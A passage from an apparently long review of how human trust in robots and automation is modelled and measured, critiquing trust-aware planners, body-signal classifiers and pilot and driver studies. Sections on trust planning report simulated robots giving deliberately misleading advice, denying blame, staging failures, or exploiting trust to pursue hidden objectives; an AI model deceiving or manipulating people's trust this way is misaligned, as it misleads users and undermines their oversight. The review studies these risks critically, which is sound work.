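They also compared their planner with one that simply maximises trust, using 10,000 simulated runs. Their planner scored significantly higher (F = 26.03, p < 0.001). But with so many runs, even a tiny difference can be statistically significant, and this F value implies that the choice of planner accounted for only about 0.3 percent of the variation in scores. The result therefore only weakly supports the paper's suggestion that maximising trust may not improve team performance, at least for this task.

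### Do the interventions require a trust variable?

Before running these experiments, Chen and colleagues checked whether a model with trust predicted people's decisions better than one without it. Both models use the expected score from leaving the robot alone:

chance of leaving the robot alone = S(b × points for success + (1 − b) × points for failure)

Here b is the person's belief that the robot will succeed with that object, and S is the sigmoid function used in OPTIMo. In the model without trust, b is a constant for each kind of object. In the model with trust, it depends on trust, T:

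b = S(gT + h)

where g and h are different for each kind of object. The first model therefore has three parameters. The second has six, or seven if one counts the noise in the trust ratings.

Chen and colleagues report each model's log-likelihood, which measures how probable the observed decisions are under that model. Higher is better, but extra parameters nearly always raise it, so a fair comparison has to penalise them. The table adds two standard measures that do this, the Akaike and Bayesian information criteria (AIC and BIC), for which lower is better. The BIC figures assume 380 decisions, five from each of the 76 people.

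| | Without trust | With trust, 6 parameters | With trust, 7 parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-likelihood | −156.40 | −153.37 | −153.37 |
| AIC | 318.8 | 318.7 | 320.7 |
| BIC | 330.6 | 342.4 | 348.3 |

The model without trust ties or scores slightly better on AIC and scores clearly better on BIC. A likelihood-ratio test gives a similar result. Its statistic, twice the difference in log-likelihood, is 6.06. Parameters with no real effect would still raise it by about 1 each on average. With three such parameters, it would reach 6.06 about 11 percent of the time, and with four, about 19 percent, both above the usual 5 percent threshold.

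The practical difference is also small. The model without trust gave people's actual decisions a typical probability of 66.3 percent, compared with 66.8 percent for the model with trust. These figures only weakly support Chen and colleagues' conclusion that modelling trust improves prediction.

The test is approximate. It treats five decisions by one person as independent, and it assumes that both log-likelihoods cover the same decisions and are the highest each model can reach. The result doesn't show that trust is irrelevant. A simpler model could use one value of g for all three kinds of object, adding only one parameter. If it improved the fit by the same amount, the p-value would be about 0.01.

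Both models also wrongly predict that someone certain of the robot's success will step in more often for a bottle than for the glass, even though dropping a bottle loses no points. Since b can't exceed 1, the highest possible chance of leaving the robot alone with a bottle is S(1), or 73 percent. Such a person would therefore step in 27 percent of the time for a bottle, but only 5 percent of the time for the glass. The equation needs a weight for how strongly people respond to points, and adding one might change how much trust contributes.

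In the later experiments, people with higher trust ratings intervened less, especially on the glass, which supports a link between trust and intervention. But the robot never failed, so trust tended to rise as people saw more successes, and a count of successes might predict the interventions as well as trust does.

### Fewer interventions from the same robot

The robots in the two groups were equally reliable, and participants' average trust ratings did not differ significantly between the groups. But one group intervened much less often, so an observer who used the intervention rate as a proxy for trust would have concluded that this group trusted its robot more.

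Chen and colleagues suggest that early successes affect trust more than later ones. People who let the comparison robot take the glass first gained a lot of trust at once, which made up for the interventions by others. The trust-planning robot gave trust time to grow before it reached for the glass, so its lower intervention rate reflects when it took its risks as well as how much people trusted it overall. The researchers could see this because they had questionnaire data that the robot didn't use.

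Fewer interventions helped the team because the robot always succeeded. If it had broken the glass 40 percent of the time, leaving it alone would have lost 1.8 points on average, and stepping in would have been the right decision. A planner with an accurate estimate of the robot's failure rate could take this into account, but one that overestimated the robot's ability would discourage people from stepping in when they should.

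The planner's choices also limit what it can learn about trust. Suppose people with high trust let the robot clear a bottle without stepping in 95 percent of the time, and people with low trust do so 85 percent of the time. If the two levels were equally likely beforehand, seeing someone not step in raises the probability of high trust only to 53 percent. If the figures for a glass are 80 and 30 percent, the same observation raises it to 73 percent. Starting with the bottle is therefore the safest choice but the least informative. A POMDP planner will sometimes take a risk to learn about trust, but only if the information raises the expected later score.

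Mangalindan, Rovira and Srivastava (2024), in *Trust-Aware Assistance Seeking in Human-Supervised Autonomy*, gave a robot a way to avoid the risk altogether. Their simulated robot collected objects from shelves, and could either attempt each one or ask its supervisor to collect it by remote control. A success earned 3 points, a failure lost 4, a request for help earned 1 and an interruption earned nothing. If the robot succeeds with probability p and the supervisor interrupts with probability q, an attempt is worth

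(1 − q) × (7p − 4)

points on average. Asking for help is better for that trial if this is less than 1. A robot that succeeds 90 percent of the time should therefore ask if the supervisor would interrupt more than about 57 percent of its attempts.

The policy that took trust into account led to better team performance than one that ignored it, and asking for help with difficult objects seemed to increase trust. But when the robot asks for help, the supervisor cannot choose between relying on it and interrupting it, so the robot's estimate of trust changes only according to the model's assumptions about how requests affect trust. A robot that wrongly estimates low trust could keep asking for help and get little evidence of its mistake.

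Requests for help also make the intervention rate harder to interpret as a measure of success. In *Assistance-Seeking in Human-Supervised Autonomy* (2024), a robot that estimated trust from people's actions had 16 interruptions, compared with 23 for a robot that always attempted the task. Some of this difference arises simply because asking for help leaves fewer attempts to interrupt. The trust-estimating robot also had a higher median score, at 65.75 against 57, which is better evidence that its policy helped.

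### Cooperation without trust

A machine can also get people to cooperate by making them cautious. In *Belief-Aware Influence and Trust (BAIT)* (Mun, Golchoubian and colleagues, 2026), 30 people drove in a simulator while an automated car tried to merge into their lane. Each person encountered three versions of the car, 20 times each. The first was predictable, and drivers learned to take advantage of it by refusing to let it in. The second behaved unpredictably so that drivers would give way. The third switched between these strategies depending on how recent merges had gone.

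Drivers gave way to the unpredictable car and the one that switched about equally, and more than to the predictable car. Their median trust ratings, out of 7, were 5 for the predictable car, 2 for the unpredictable one and 3 for the one that switched. If researchers counted giving way as a sign of trust, they would rank the most trusted car last. Mun and colleagues say that the switching car preserved trust, but it did so only compared with the unpredictable car.

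A robot's message after a mistake can also keep people relying on it. *Modeling Trust Dynamics in Robot-Assisted Delivery* estimated how four messages affected trust after a hospital robot failed to deliver medicine. The model treats trust as either high or low.

| Message after a failure | Chance that high trust stays high | Chance that low trust becomes high |
|---|---|---|
| Denial of blame | 0.88 | 0 |
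| Short explanation | 0.83 | 0 |
| Long explanation | 0.74 | 0.10 |
| Apology and promise | 0.67 | 0.04 |

A planner designed only to keep estimated trust high would have the robot deny blame when speaking to people who trusted it and give long explanations only to people who didn't. The paper advises against denial when the robot is at fault. The ranking is uncertain because it comes from 16 people who made 60 choices each. The robot failed a quarter of the time, so there were at most about 240 failures to divide among the four messages.

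The scoring in this experiment also shows why keeping trust high can be a poor goal. Sending the robot earned 50 points if it succeeded and lost 100 if it failed, for an average gain of 12.5 points. Delivering by hand earned 30. Participants were told to maximise their score, so a message that kept them sending the robot lowered their score by an average of 17.5 points per delivery, although it saved them the effort of steering.

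### Limiting what the robot does for trust

In some models the best plan is to lower trust. *Reverse Psychology in Trust-Aware Human-Robot Interaction* simulated a robot that searches 15 sites for threats and advises its human partner whether to wear protective gear. The robot gave honest advice when its model assumed that a distrustful partner would ignore the advice and use their own judgement. When the model assumed that a distrustful partner would do the opposite of what the robot said, the robot sometimes gave bad advice on purpose. The partner would then reverse the advice and act correctly, and each apparent mistake made them more likely to reverse the next piece of advice.

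In runs with an accurate robot and a partner who did behave this way, trust started at 0.33 and ended at 0.22 on average. Adding a reward for gaining trust raised average final trust to 0.35, but the average mission score worsened from −768 to −833. These simulations show how much a plan can depend on the assumed link between trust and behaviour, but not how often people behave like this partner.

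Guo and colleagues later developed a way to limit how much performance a robot gives up for trust. They use reward shaping, which means adding a bonus to the task score to change the robot's plan:

bonus = γΦ(next state) − Φ(current state)

Φ is a value that the designer assigns to each state of trust, and γ is a number below 1 that makes later points count for less. Over N rounds, the intermediate terms cancel out, leaving

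total bonus = γᴺΦ(final state) − Φ(starting state)

Every plan starts in the same state, so the bonus can favour one plan over another only through the final state. If the possible final values of Φ differ by at most ε ÷ γᴺ, pursuing the bonus can't reduce the expected task score by more than ε.

They tested this in a similar simulated search, again assuming that a distrustful partner would do the opposite of what the robot advised. With ε set to 0, the robot gave misleading advice whenever trust fell below a threshold. With ε at 30, it gave honest advice over a wider range of trust, and with ε at 300, it did so in most cases. In this simulation, the penalty when an unprotected person meets a threat is 110 points, so a limit of 300 allows a loss equal to nearly three such encounters. The limit holds only if the model of the partner is correct.

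The same method can reward the robot for raising or lowering trust toward a chosen level. Williams and colleagues plan a similar feedback loop, in which a team of robots would adjust its behaviour to guide a supervisor's trust to an appropriate level. Either approach could improve calibration if the designer bases the target on the robot's actual reliability.

Webb and Hunt (2026), in *Active Trust Management for Successful Human-Robot Teaming*, propose aiming for sufficient rather than maximum trust. They focus on dangerous work such as search and rescue, where the trust a task requires can change during a mission. If trust is too low, the robot can try to build or repair it. If trust is too high for what the robot can do, the robot can reduce it, for example by warning about its limitations. The team can also lower the trust the task requires by giving people more control.

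The table-clearing scores show what "sufficient" trust could mean. A person who decides purely on points will let the robot clear the glass only if they think it has at least a 75 percent chance of succeeding. For the can, the threshold is 67 percent. If they already put its chances at 80 percent, more trust wouldn't change their decisions. But sufficient trust can still be more than the robot's reliability justifies. If it breaks four glasses in ten, convincing people that it succeeds 75 percent of the time would lead them to let it clear the glass, and more glasses would break. It would be better to leave the glass to the person, which is the kind of handover that Webb and Hunt recommend.

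Webb and Hunt's proposal still depends on behavioural proxies. They suggest that a robot could try to repair trust when people override it more often or delegate less to it. But people may also override a robot more because it has started to perform badly, in which case fixing the robot matters more than restoring trust. The robot should therefore check its own performance before trying to repair trust. The proposal is an outline that Webb and Hunt have not yet tested as a whole.

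### The case for planning around trust

Designers can reply that every robot affects trust, whether or not it plans to. The comparison robot ignored trust, so it reached for the glass first and alarmed people who had no reason to worry. The robot that planned around trust started with the bottles, which gave people true evidence of what it could do before they had to risk the glass. A new waiter might sensibly carry the water before the crystal for the same reason.

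Chen and colleagues' robot also tries to maximise a score that it shares with the person, and builds trust only when that raises the score. Losey and Sadigh's *Robots that Take Advantage of Human Trust* (2019) studies a more troubling case, in which the person doesn't know the robot's objective and tries to infer it from the robot's actions. A robot that anticipates this can choose actions for the impression they give, and exploit the person's trust to pursue its own objective more efficiently. Sharing an objective removes much of this danger, as long as the score includes everything the person cares about.

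The defence is weaker when success on the early tasks is a poor predictor of success on the later ones. Picking up a plastic bottle is limited evidence that a robot can handle a wine glass. If a robot had never handled glass safely, a run of successes with bottles could make people too relaxed.

Chen and colleagues add that their planner could help people who trust a robot too much by making the robot fail on purpose, which might lower their trust. This could improve the team's later decisions, but it would also be deceptive. Their model assumes that people don't expect the robot to deceive them. A person who discovered that a failure was staged would have reason to doubt the robot's other actions, including its successes. A plain warning that the robot often drops glasses could lower trust without a staged failure.

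## Trust classifiers trained on movement, gaze and body signals

OPTIMo and the table-clearing robot use equations that researchers wrote to describe how trust affects behaviour. In supervised learning, a program learns the connection from labelled examples instead. Researchers record something about a person, such as their movements or heart rate, and attach a label that stands for their trust at the time. The program looks for a rule that predicts the labels from the recordings, and the researchers test the rule on new examples. If the labels are categories, the program is called a classifier. A classifier doesn't need a theory of trust, but it can measure trust only as well as its labels do.

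### Pouring chemicals beside a robot arm

In *Estimating Trust in Human-Robot Collaboration through Behavioral Indicators and Explainability*, Campagna, Lagomarsino and colleagues (2025) asked 14 students and research staff to mix chemicals with a robot arm. Each participant held a beaker steady while the robot brought over another and poured its contents in. The researchers said the chemicals were hazardous, but they were coarse salt.

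Each person did this 16 times. An algorithm varied three settings of the robot's path: its duration (5 to 10 seconds), its distance from the person's body (52 to 65 centimetres) and the pouring height (26 to 40 centimetres). From the second time on, the person compared the latest path with their favourite so far and chose the one that better promoted trust. This gave 15 comparisons per person, or 210 in all.

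The researchers calculated seven indicators, five from the person's movements and two from the robot's.

| Indicator | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Attention to the gripper | How directly the person's head faced the robot's gripper |
| Attention to the task | How directly the head faced the pouring area |
| Displacement | How far the head moved from its starting position |
| Speed matching | How closely the hand's speed followed the gripper's |
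| Reaction time | The gap between the robot's start and the person's, divided by the duration of the robot's path |
| Predictability | How smoothly the robot moved |
| Legibility | How gently the robot's path curved |

The researchers did not use an eye tracker, so someone who glanced at the robot without turning their head would seem not to have looked. They dropped attention to the gripper because it overlapped with attention to the task. For each comparison, the classifiers received the difference between the two paths on the other six indicators and predicted which path the person had chosen.

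| Classifier | How it decides | Accuracy | Area under the curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | Combines many decision trees | 80.09% | 0.87 |
| Nearest neighbours | Goes by the most similar examples | 80.97% | 0.87 |
| Support vector machine | Draws a boundary between the two groups | 80.02% | 0.84 |
| Voting classifier | Combines the other three | 84.07% | 0.90 |

Accuracy is the share of predictions that are right. The area under the curve is the chance that the classifier scores a randomly chosen case where the person chose the new path higher than one where they didn't. Guessing gives an area of 0.5, and perfect ranking gives 1.

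Suppose a classifier gives scores of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4 to three comparisons where the person chose the new path, and 0.6 and 0.2 to two where they kept the old one. If scores above 0.5 count as predictions of the new path, three of the five predictions are right, so accuracy is 60 percent. Lowering the cut-off to 0.3 raises accuracy to 80 percent. The area under the curve doesn't depend on the cut-off. The new-path case has the higher score in five of the six possible pairings of a new-path case with an old-path case, so the area is 5 ÷ 6, or 0.83.

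### Tested on invented data

Campagna and colleagues added 630 synthetic comparisons because the 210 real ones were few for this kind of training. They drew each indicator's value at random from a bell curve fitted to the real data, then gave each synthetic comparison the most common label among its five nearest real ones. They also added examples of the rarer label until both labels were equally common. Synthetic examples can help train a classifier, but a fair test of it should use only real choices.

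The paper does not say that the researchers kept synthetic examples out of the test set, and the reported accuracies suggest they did not. If 80.97 percent is the share of correct predictions in one test set, that set had at least 226 comparisons, more than the real data contains. Three of the four accuracies fit a test set of exactly 226, with 181, 183 and 190 correct predictions. Averaging accuracy over five equal groups of the real data could not produce these figures either.

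The voting classifier's accuracy on real comparisons could be much lower than its reported 84 percent. If the test set was a random fifth of the enlarged data, only about 42 of its 226 comparisons were real. The synthetic ones are probably easier to predict, since their labels follow a simple rule. If the classifier got 90 percent of the synthetic ones right, it needed only 24 of the 42 real ones, or 57 percent, to reach 84 percent overall.

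### Trust, comfort or liking?

Campagna and colleagues asked about trust, but the labels record which path people preferred. They acknowledge that a preference doesn't measure the absolute level of trust. People have to choose one path whether they distrust both or trust both completely.

People could also have preferred a wider gap because it was more comfortable, or a faster path because they were tired of holding a beaker, without thinking the robot any less likely to spill. To tell these explanations apart, the researchers could have asked separate questions about comfort, liking and the risk of a spill, or varied the robot's reliability while keeping its path the same.

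Some indicators also depend on the path. Someone who starts moving one second after the robot has a reaction time score of 0.2 on a 5-second path but 0.1 on a 10-second path. Predictability and legibility describe only the robot. The classifiers could therefore have learned which paths people like without learning much about body language. A classifier that used only the three path settings would show how much the person's movements add, but the paper does not report one.

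### Differences between people

The researchers identified which indicators mattered by calculating SHAP values, which measure how far each input pushed a prediction toward one answer or the other. Reaction time had the most influence (0.197 on average), followed by attention to the task (0.183). Across the group, a large drop in attention pushed the prediction toward the new path. Participant 14 followed this pattern, but for Participant 6, more attention was associated with choosing the new path.

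Both patterns could reflect trust. One person may look away because they are relaxed about the pouring, while another may concentrate on the beaker because they no longer feel they need to watch the arm. But the real difference may be smaller than it appears, because each person made only 15 comparisons and SHAP values describe the classifier's rule, not the causes of people's choices.

The meaning of gaze also changes with the task, because people look at a text to learn from it but look at the road in an automated car to check on the car. *Understanding Trust Toward Human versus AI-generated Health Information* (2025) describes long looks at a text as a typical sign of trust in it, whereas researchers who study automated driving usually count looks at the road as a sign of distrust.

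One solution is to train a separate classifier for each person. *A Classification Model for Sensing Human Trust in Machines* used brain and skin signals from 45 people and found that choosing different measures for each person gave higher average accuracy than using the same measures for everyone. But a personal classifier needs labelled examples from its user, so the robot would first have to ask many of the questions that the classifier was meant to replace.

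### Will it work for a new person?

Campagna and colleagues kept the proportions of the two labels equal in the training and test data, but they did not split the data by person. Comparisons from the same person could therefore appear in both sets, so the results apply at best to further choices by the same 14 people.

Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026) say in *Model validation in machine learning* that a test should hold out whatever will be new when the system is in use. For a robot that will meet new workers, this means leave-one-subject-out testing, which treats each participant in turn as a new person, much as Guo and Yang did with their drone data. Baygin and colleagues add that 600 brain recordings from 30 people count as only 30 independent cases for a claim about new people.

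The way data are split into training and test sets can greatly change a classifier's measured performance. *Quantifying Methodological Inflation in Clinical Machine Learning* (2026) examined classifiers that detect Parkinson's disease from voice recordings. The area under the curve was 0.892 when the recordings were split at random, but only 0.693 when all of each person's recordings were kept on the same side of the split.

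*Using Physiological Measures, Gaze, and Facial Expressions to Model Human Trust* (Green and Iqbal, 2025) reports 97.5 percent accuracy, and this problem may explain much of it. Thirty participants each did word searches while supervising a robot arm as it made four sandwiches. The researchers told them that a bonus depended on both tasks, though everyone received it. For half the participants, the robot misplaced an ingredient in each of the last two sandwiches. A wristband, eye-tracking glasses and a camera recorded the participants, who rated their trust from 1 to 5 after each sandwich.

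The classifiers predicted this rating from 30-second windows of data, with a new window starting every 10 seconds. The table compares Extra Trees, a relative of the random forest, with logistic regression, which fits a much simpler rule.

| Signals | Extra Trees | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|
| Pulse | 52.6% | 55.1% |
| Facial expression | 57.5% | 55.2% |
| Skin temperature | 64.1% | 52.6% |
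| Skin conductance (sweating) | 67.9% | 62.1% |
| Gaze | 72.8% | 57.1% |
| Skin conductance and temperature | 92.5% | 62.5% |
| Everything except facial expression | 97.5% | 57.2% |
| Everything | 75.0% | 57.5% |

Each sandwich took about four minutes, which gives 22 windows. Thirty people with four sandwiches each produced about 2,640 windows but only 120 ratings. Green and Iqbal used ten-fold cross-validation, which divides the data into ten groups and tests on each group after training on the other nine. They do not mention keeping each person's windows in the same group. If they assigned windows at random, nearly every test window shared 20 of its 30 seconds, and its label, with a window in the training data.

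In that case, a classifier could do well just by recognising the session. Skin temperature would help because it changes slowly, and Extra Trees can learn the many small rules needed to tell sessions apart, while logistic regression can't. *Subject Cross Validation in Human Activity Recognition* (2019) found a similar effect with movement data, where overlapping windows inflated the results of ordinary cross-validation but made little difference when the classifier was tested on new people.

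The timing of the labels supports the same conclusion. The robot made its mistake with the fourth of five ingredients, but the rating the person gave at the end labelled every window of that task. In the first faulty task, the windows before the mistake therefore have a rating that the person gave after seeing it. A classifier that is right about nearly all windows must also be right about many of these, and it can't be using the person's reaction to the mistake to classify them.

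Gaze was still the best single signal. But as with the drivers' side task, people may look at the puzzles because they want the bonus, not because they trust the robot.

Using only one decision from each person avoids the overlap between training and test data. Shamszare and Choudhury (2025), in *Multi-Modal Machine Learning for Early Trust Prediction in Human-AI Interaction*, recorded the faces and skin responses of 60 people while they used an app for assessing attention deficit hyperactivity disorder. The label was whether the person followed the AI's recommendation or a human's, so it measured which adviser they preferred rather than how much they trusted either.

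The classifier was right for 10 of the 12 people in the test set, but always guessing "AI" would have been right for 8. With so few people, the true accuracy could be from about 55 to 95 percent. The area under the curve was 0.87 for data from 6 to 3 seconds before the decision and 0.66 for the last 3 seconds. It would be surprising if the signals became less informative as the decision approached, and the difference may be due to chance.

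A classifier that fails on people outside its training data could still be useful after a short period of adjustment to each new user. *Take it Personally* (2026), which studies emotion detection from pulse signals, compares training on other people only, on other people plus the user's first few days, and on the user's first few days alone. Trust researchers could use the same comparison to find out how much data a robot needs from each new worker.

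### When effort looks like trust

In *PPTP* (Guo, Fan and colleagues, 2025), 30 people took turns with a robot to build structures from ten blocks. On their turns, participants moved the robot arm with a keyboard. They could see the blocks directly in the easy version, only through cameras in the medium version, and only through upside-down camera images in the hard version. They rated their trust after each block.

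A classifier sorted these ratings into three levels with 81.1 percent accuracy, using heart, skin and muscle signals and a measure of how stable the structure was. Accuracy was 78.5 percent with the body signals alone and 73.1 percent with stability alone, so the body signals added information. But ratings of trust and mental workload were both lowest in the easy version and highest in the hard one, so a classifier that detected only effort would have seemed to detect trust. Trust may have risen because people found their own turns harder and lost self-confidence, which would make the robot seem more capable by comparison.

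In *Inferring trust in recommendation systems from brain, behavioural, and physiological data*, Cheung, Shih and colleagues (2025) looked for signals that differ between systems people trust more and less, but did not train a classifier. They recruited 30 people and analysed data from 28. Before each 10-second song excerpt, a recommender predicted whether the participant would like it. The recommenders were right 80, 50 or 20 percent of the time, judged by ratings the participants had given months earlier. Each person heard 60 excerpts with each recommender and rated their trust in it after every tenth excerpt.

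Participants' trust ratings differed clearly between all three recommenders. Theta waves, a slow brain rhythm, were measured over the front of the head. They were weakest with the 80 percent recommender, but their strength did not differ significantly between the other two, so an estimate of trust based on them would have missed a difference that participants reported. Cheung and colleagues link these waves to mental control, which people need more of when they are uncertain. Pupil size during the predictions did not differ between any of the recommenders.

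Behaviour was not a clear guide to trust either. A prediction of "dislike" lowered ratings of previously liked songs by 0.78 points on a nine-point scale. The researchers found no difference in influence between the recommenders in their main analysis, but when they compared ratings of the same songs, "dislike" predictions from the 80 percent recommender lowered ratings by about a quarter of a point more than those from the 20 percent one. So people were influenced even by a recommender they did not trust, perhaps because they had nothing to lose.

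### When a robot makes social mistakes

Effort rose with trust in Guo, Fan and colleagues' experiment, but it seems to have risen as trust fell in *Multilevel dynamics of the brain, hormones, mind, and behavior* (Topoglu, Krueger and colleagues, 2026). Fifty men talked with Pepper, a humanoid robot controlled by a hidden person. The robot gestured, nodded and made eye contact with one group, and used the same words but stayed motionless with the other. After two good conversations, it began to interrupt, make irrelevant remarks and defend its suggestions illogically.

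Drexel University's *An Expressive Robot Has More to Lose When It Makes Mistakes* describes a study that measured participants' brain activity with a forehead sensor and the hormone oxytocin with saliva samples. The researchers also recorded reported trust and how often participants changed a decision to match the robot's suggestion. The paper reports that the robot's errors cut its influence by more than half, and that reported trust dropped sharply for both versions of the robot.

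The brain measurements showed a difference between the robots that the ratings had missed. Activity rose in two brain regions when the expressive robot made errors, but not when the motionless one did. One region responds to broken expectations, and people use the other to work out what others intend. People may have taken the expressive robot's errors as rudeness and the motionless robot's as malfunctions, which might call for different repairs. But this brain activity would have failed as a measure of trust, because it would have missed the loss of trust in the motionless robot.

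When the expressive robot made errors, people with higher oxytocin trusted it less and took its advice less often. A rise in oxytocin is therefore not necessarily a sign of trust, although the hormone is best known for its role in bonding. Topoglu and colleagues suggest that it reflects vigilance. Stress is another possible cause of the higher levels. *Touching the social robot PARO reduces pain perception and salivary oxytocin levels* cites several studies in which oxytocin rose with stress, and in its own experiment the hormone fell in people who interacted with PARO.

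Interruptions are stressful and illogical arguments take effort to follow, regardless of how reliable a person thinks the robot is. Ayaz, de Visser and colleagues (2026) say in *Why a friendlier robot loses your trust faster when It messes up* that people had to work harder to make sense of the expressive robot's errors. The brain activity could therefore reflect this effort, and the same errors could separately have caused the distrust.

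The cause is harder to identify because the errors always came in the third conversation, when participants may also have been tired or bored. Topoglu and colleagues report that further analyses with a balanced order gave weak support in the same direction. The proposed chain from brain activity to oxytocin to lower trust to less influence also comes from exploratory analyses, and all the participants were young men.

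A useful next experiment would include a reliable robot whose arguments are sound but hard to follow. If people still trusted the robot and took its advice while showing the same brain activity and oxytocin response, these signals would reflect effort or stress rather than distrust.

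## Pilots, drivers and evacuees whose actions and stated trust disagree

Mental workload can change how people use a machine, as well as their brain and body signals. In a US Army experiment, Ranes, Vogl and Atchley (2025) tested 17 military aviators who averaged about 2,200 flight hours (*The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks*). The pilots accepted help from automation more often when their workload was high, but their trust ratings did not predict whether they accepted it.

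Each pilot completed four simulator trials of about five minutes each, doing four tasks at once: monitoring systems, handling communications, tracking a target and managing resources. Each task had an automated aid that the pilot could switch on at any time. If performance on a task fell too low, the simulator prompted the pilot to switch on the aid. The aids were 70 percent accurate in two trials and 90 percent accurate in the other two.

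Before the trials, the pilots answered six questions about their general trust in automation. After each trial, they rated the aids on the Trust in Automation Scale. Pilots with more general trust gave the aids higher ratings (p = 0.047), but neither questionnaire predicted how the pilots used the aids.

| Measure of use | Link with general trust | Link with trust after each trial | What did predict it |
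|---|---|---|---|
| Switching on an aid without a prompt | p = 0.74 | p = 0.99 | Type of task |
| Switching on an aid after a prompt | p = 0.72 | p = 0.39 | Workload |
| Share of time an aid was on | p > 0.48 | p > 0.48 | Whether the pilot had switched it on, with or without a prompt |

(The paper gives p-values for these links but no correlation coefficients. Its summary puts all of them above 0.48, which overlooks the 0.39 for prompts.)

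A study of 17 pilots can detect a strong correlation between trust and use but will usually miss a modest one. If each pilot contributes one trust score and one figure for use, the correlation must reach about 0.48 to be statistically significant. The study would detect a true correlation of 0.5 only about half the time, and one of 0.15 about 9 percent of the time. Running four trials per pilot makes it easier to detect changes in one pilot's trust, but it doesn't add pilots to compare. The results therefore make a very close match between general trust and use unlikely, but a modest one is still possible.

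The effect of task type was visible even in this sample. Pilots switched on the resource management aid without a prompt in 59 of 68 trials and the tracking aid in 51, but the communications aid in only 25 and the monitoring aid in 24. They gave one trust rating per trial for the automation as a whole, which can't be used to explain why a pilot hands over one task and keeps another. Soh and colleagues found a similar problem with household robots, where a general questionnaire was a poor guide to trust in a different type of task.

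The accuracy of the aids made no significant difference to how much pilots used them. Ranes and colleagues suggest that both levels of accuracy seemed good enough. They don't report whether the trust ratings differed between the two levels, which would help to explain the result. If ratings rose with accuracy but use did not, use would be a poor proxy for trust. If neither changed, the pilots may not have noticed the difference in a few five-minute trials.

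Pilots also kept an aid on longer when they had switched it on without a prompt. Ranes and colleagues take this as evidence that people value control, but a pilot can switch on an aid at the start of a trial, while a prompt appears only after performance has dropped, when less time is left for the aid to stay on.

Ranes and colleagues conclude that questionnaires are not enough and that researchers need trust measures "that capture behavior rather than belief". The first claim is reasonable if the aim is to predict use, but the second assumes that use reflects trust, which their results give little reason to believe. Use depended on workload and the type of task. Using the aids was also associated with higher scores, so a pilot who wanted a good score had a reason to switch an aid on even if they doubted it.

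### Hands near the steering wheel

Petkac, Sato and colleagues (2025), in *Dissociation of subjective and objective measures of trust in vehicle automation*, inferred trust from where drivers put their hands in video of 25 people using a driving simulator. The automated car behaved the same way for everyone, but the instructions differed. The experimenters told one group, the active supervisors, to keep their hands on the wheel, a foot over the brakes and their attention on the road. They told the passive supervisors that the car would do all the driving, but that they should be ready to take over if prompted.

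Each person went through eight near misses, in which an experimenter steered another vehicle into the car's path. The researchers scored the position of the driver's hands at five moments, from 1.5 seconds before a collision alert to half a second after it, on a scale from 1 (both hands resting away from the wheel) to 5 (at least one hand at the top of it). They took a higher hand position as a sign of less trust, because Yu and colleagues had found in 2021 that drivers with lower trust ratings held the wheel higher.

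| Measure | Active supervisors | Passive supervisors | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand position | 3.60 | 2.45 | p = 0.007 |
| Trust in Automation Scale | 3.56 | 3.70 | Not significant |
| A second trust questionnaire | 6.88 | 8.53 | p = 0.19 |

Petkac and colleagues conclude that the active supervisors trusted the car less and that the questionnaires did not detect this difference. Drivers filled in the questionnaires after all eight scenarios, so they may have forgotten how they felt during them.

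A simpler explanation is that the active supervisors had their hands on the wheel because the experimenters had told them to. Petkac and colleagues mention that the passive supervisors may likewise have been following their instruction to wait for a request. Comparing the groups therefore can't separate the effect of trust from that of obeying instructions.

The ratings may not conflict with the hand scores, because the active supervisors also reported less trust on both questionnaires. The gap on the second questionnaire was about half a standard deviation, and a study with 25 people would detect a true gap of that size only about a quarter of the time.

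Comparing drivers within each group is a better test, because drivers in the same group had the same instructions. Petkac and colleagues found only one significant correlation between hand position and ratings within the groups. Among the passive supervisors, drivers who reported less distrust held their hands higher (a correlation of −0.65), the opposite of what would be expected. With about a dozen people per group and several correlations tested, this could easily be chance.

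The paper also reports that hands rose as the alert approached, which the researchers interpret as a gradual loss of trust. The change accounted for only 0.06 percent of the variation in hand position. The stated p-value of 0.03 matches the test without the statistical correction that the researchers said they applied. With the correction, the p-value is about 0.08.

Even if the drivers did raise their hands, they may only have been careful. Suppose a driver believes that the car handles any situation correctly 99 percent of the time, and holds the wheel whenever the expected loss from a mistake is above 1 point. On an empty road, where a mistake would lose 10 points, the expected loss is 0.1 points and the driver's hands stay down. Near a busy junction, where a mistake would lose 1,000 points, the expected loss is 10 points and the driver takes hold of the wheel, even though their belief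 in the car hasn't changed.

*Flight Testing an Optionally Piloted Aircraft* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2025) reviews about 200 hours of flight tests of a small plane that can fly itself. The pilot's hand hovered over the autopilot's disengage switch during takeoff but not in level flight. Wang and colleagues explain this with a threshold, the amount of trust a situation requires, which rises with risk. The pilot takes over when the threshold exceeds their trust in the autopilot, so a hovering hand may show only that the pilot's trust is close to the threshold.

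This account fits the prudence explanation well, but the flight tests are weak evidence for it. Two pilots and three engineers estimated their past trust by watching recordings, using body language as one clue. They may therefore have inferred their trust partly from the hand positions that trust is supposed to explain. The tests are better evidence that even a real takeover can come from impatience. The pilot sometimes steered the plane on the ground by hand because the autopilot accelerated and braked too gently.

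### When ratings and actions move together

*How Can I Trust You?* (Ebinger, Neuhuber and Kubicek, 2025) found that people's actions and stated trust agreed, which the hand study did not. Forty people supervised an automated car on a simulated motorway and could watch YouTube on a tablet while it drove. The first drive was sunny and uneventful. In the second, there was heavy rain and poor visibility, the car swerved slightly four times, and participants believed that half their pay depended on how well they drove.

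| Measure | Low-risk drive | High-risk drive |
|---|---|---|
| Average trust rating, from 1 to 7 | 5.72 | 3.77 |
| Average number of takeovers | 1.32 | 3.32 |
| Share of time looking at the video | 42% | 27% |

All three changes were large and statistically significant. The researchers asked for a trust rating eight times during each drive, so drivers didn't have to remember how they had felt. This may be one reason the ratings tracked behaviour better than in the hand study. Another possible reason is that the two drives differed much more than the moments before and after an alert did.

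The result still doesn't show that lower trust caused the takeovers. The swerves may have lowered drivers' trust, but the rain and the money also gave them a reason to be careful, whether or not they trusted the car. A version with rain and money but no swerves could test how much behaviour changes when the car performs equally well. Ebinger and colleagues also compare only group averages, and don't report whether the drivers who lost the most trust took over most often.

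On a third drive, the car failed and swerved sharply into the next lane. Drivers' stated trust dropped at once and took longer to rebuild, but they stopped watching the road about as quickly as they had started. Someone judging trust by gaze alone might therefore have thought it recovered sooner than it did.

### Steering torque

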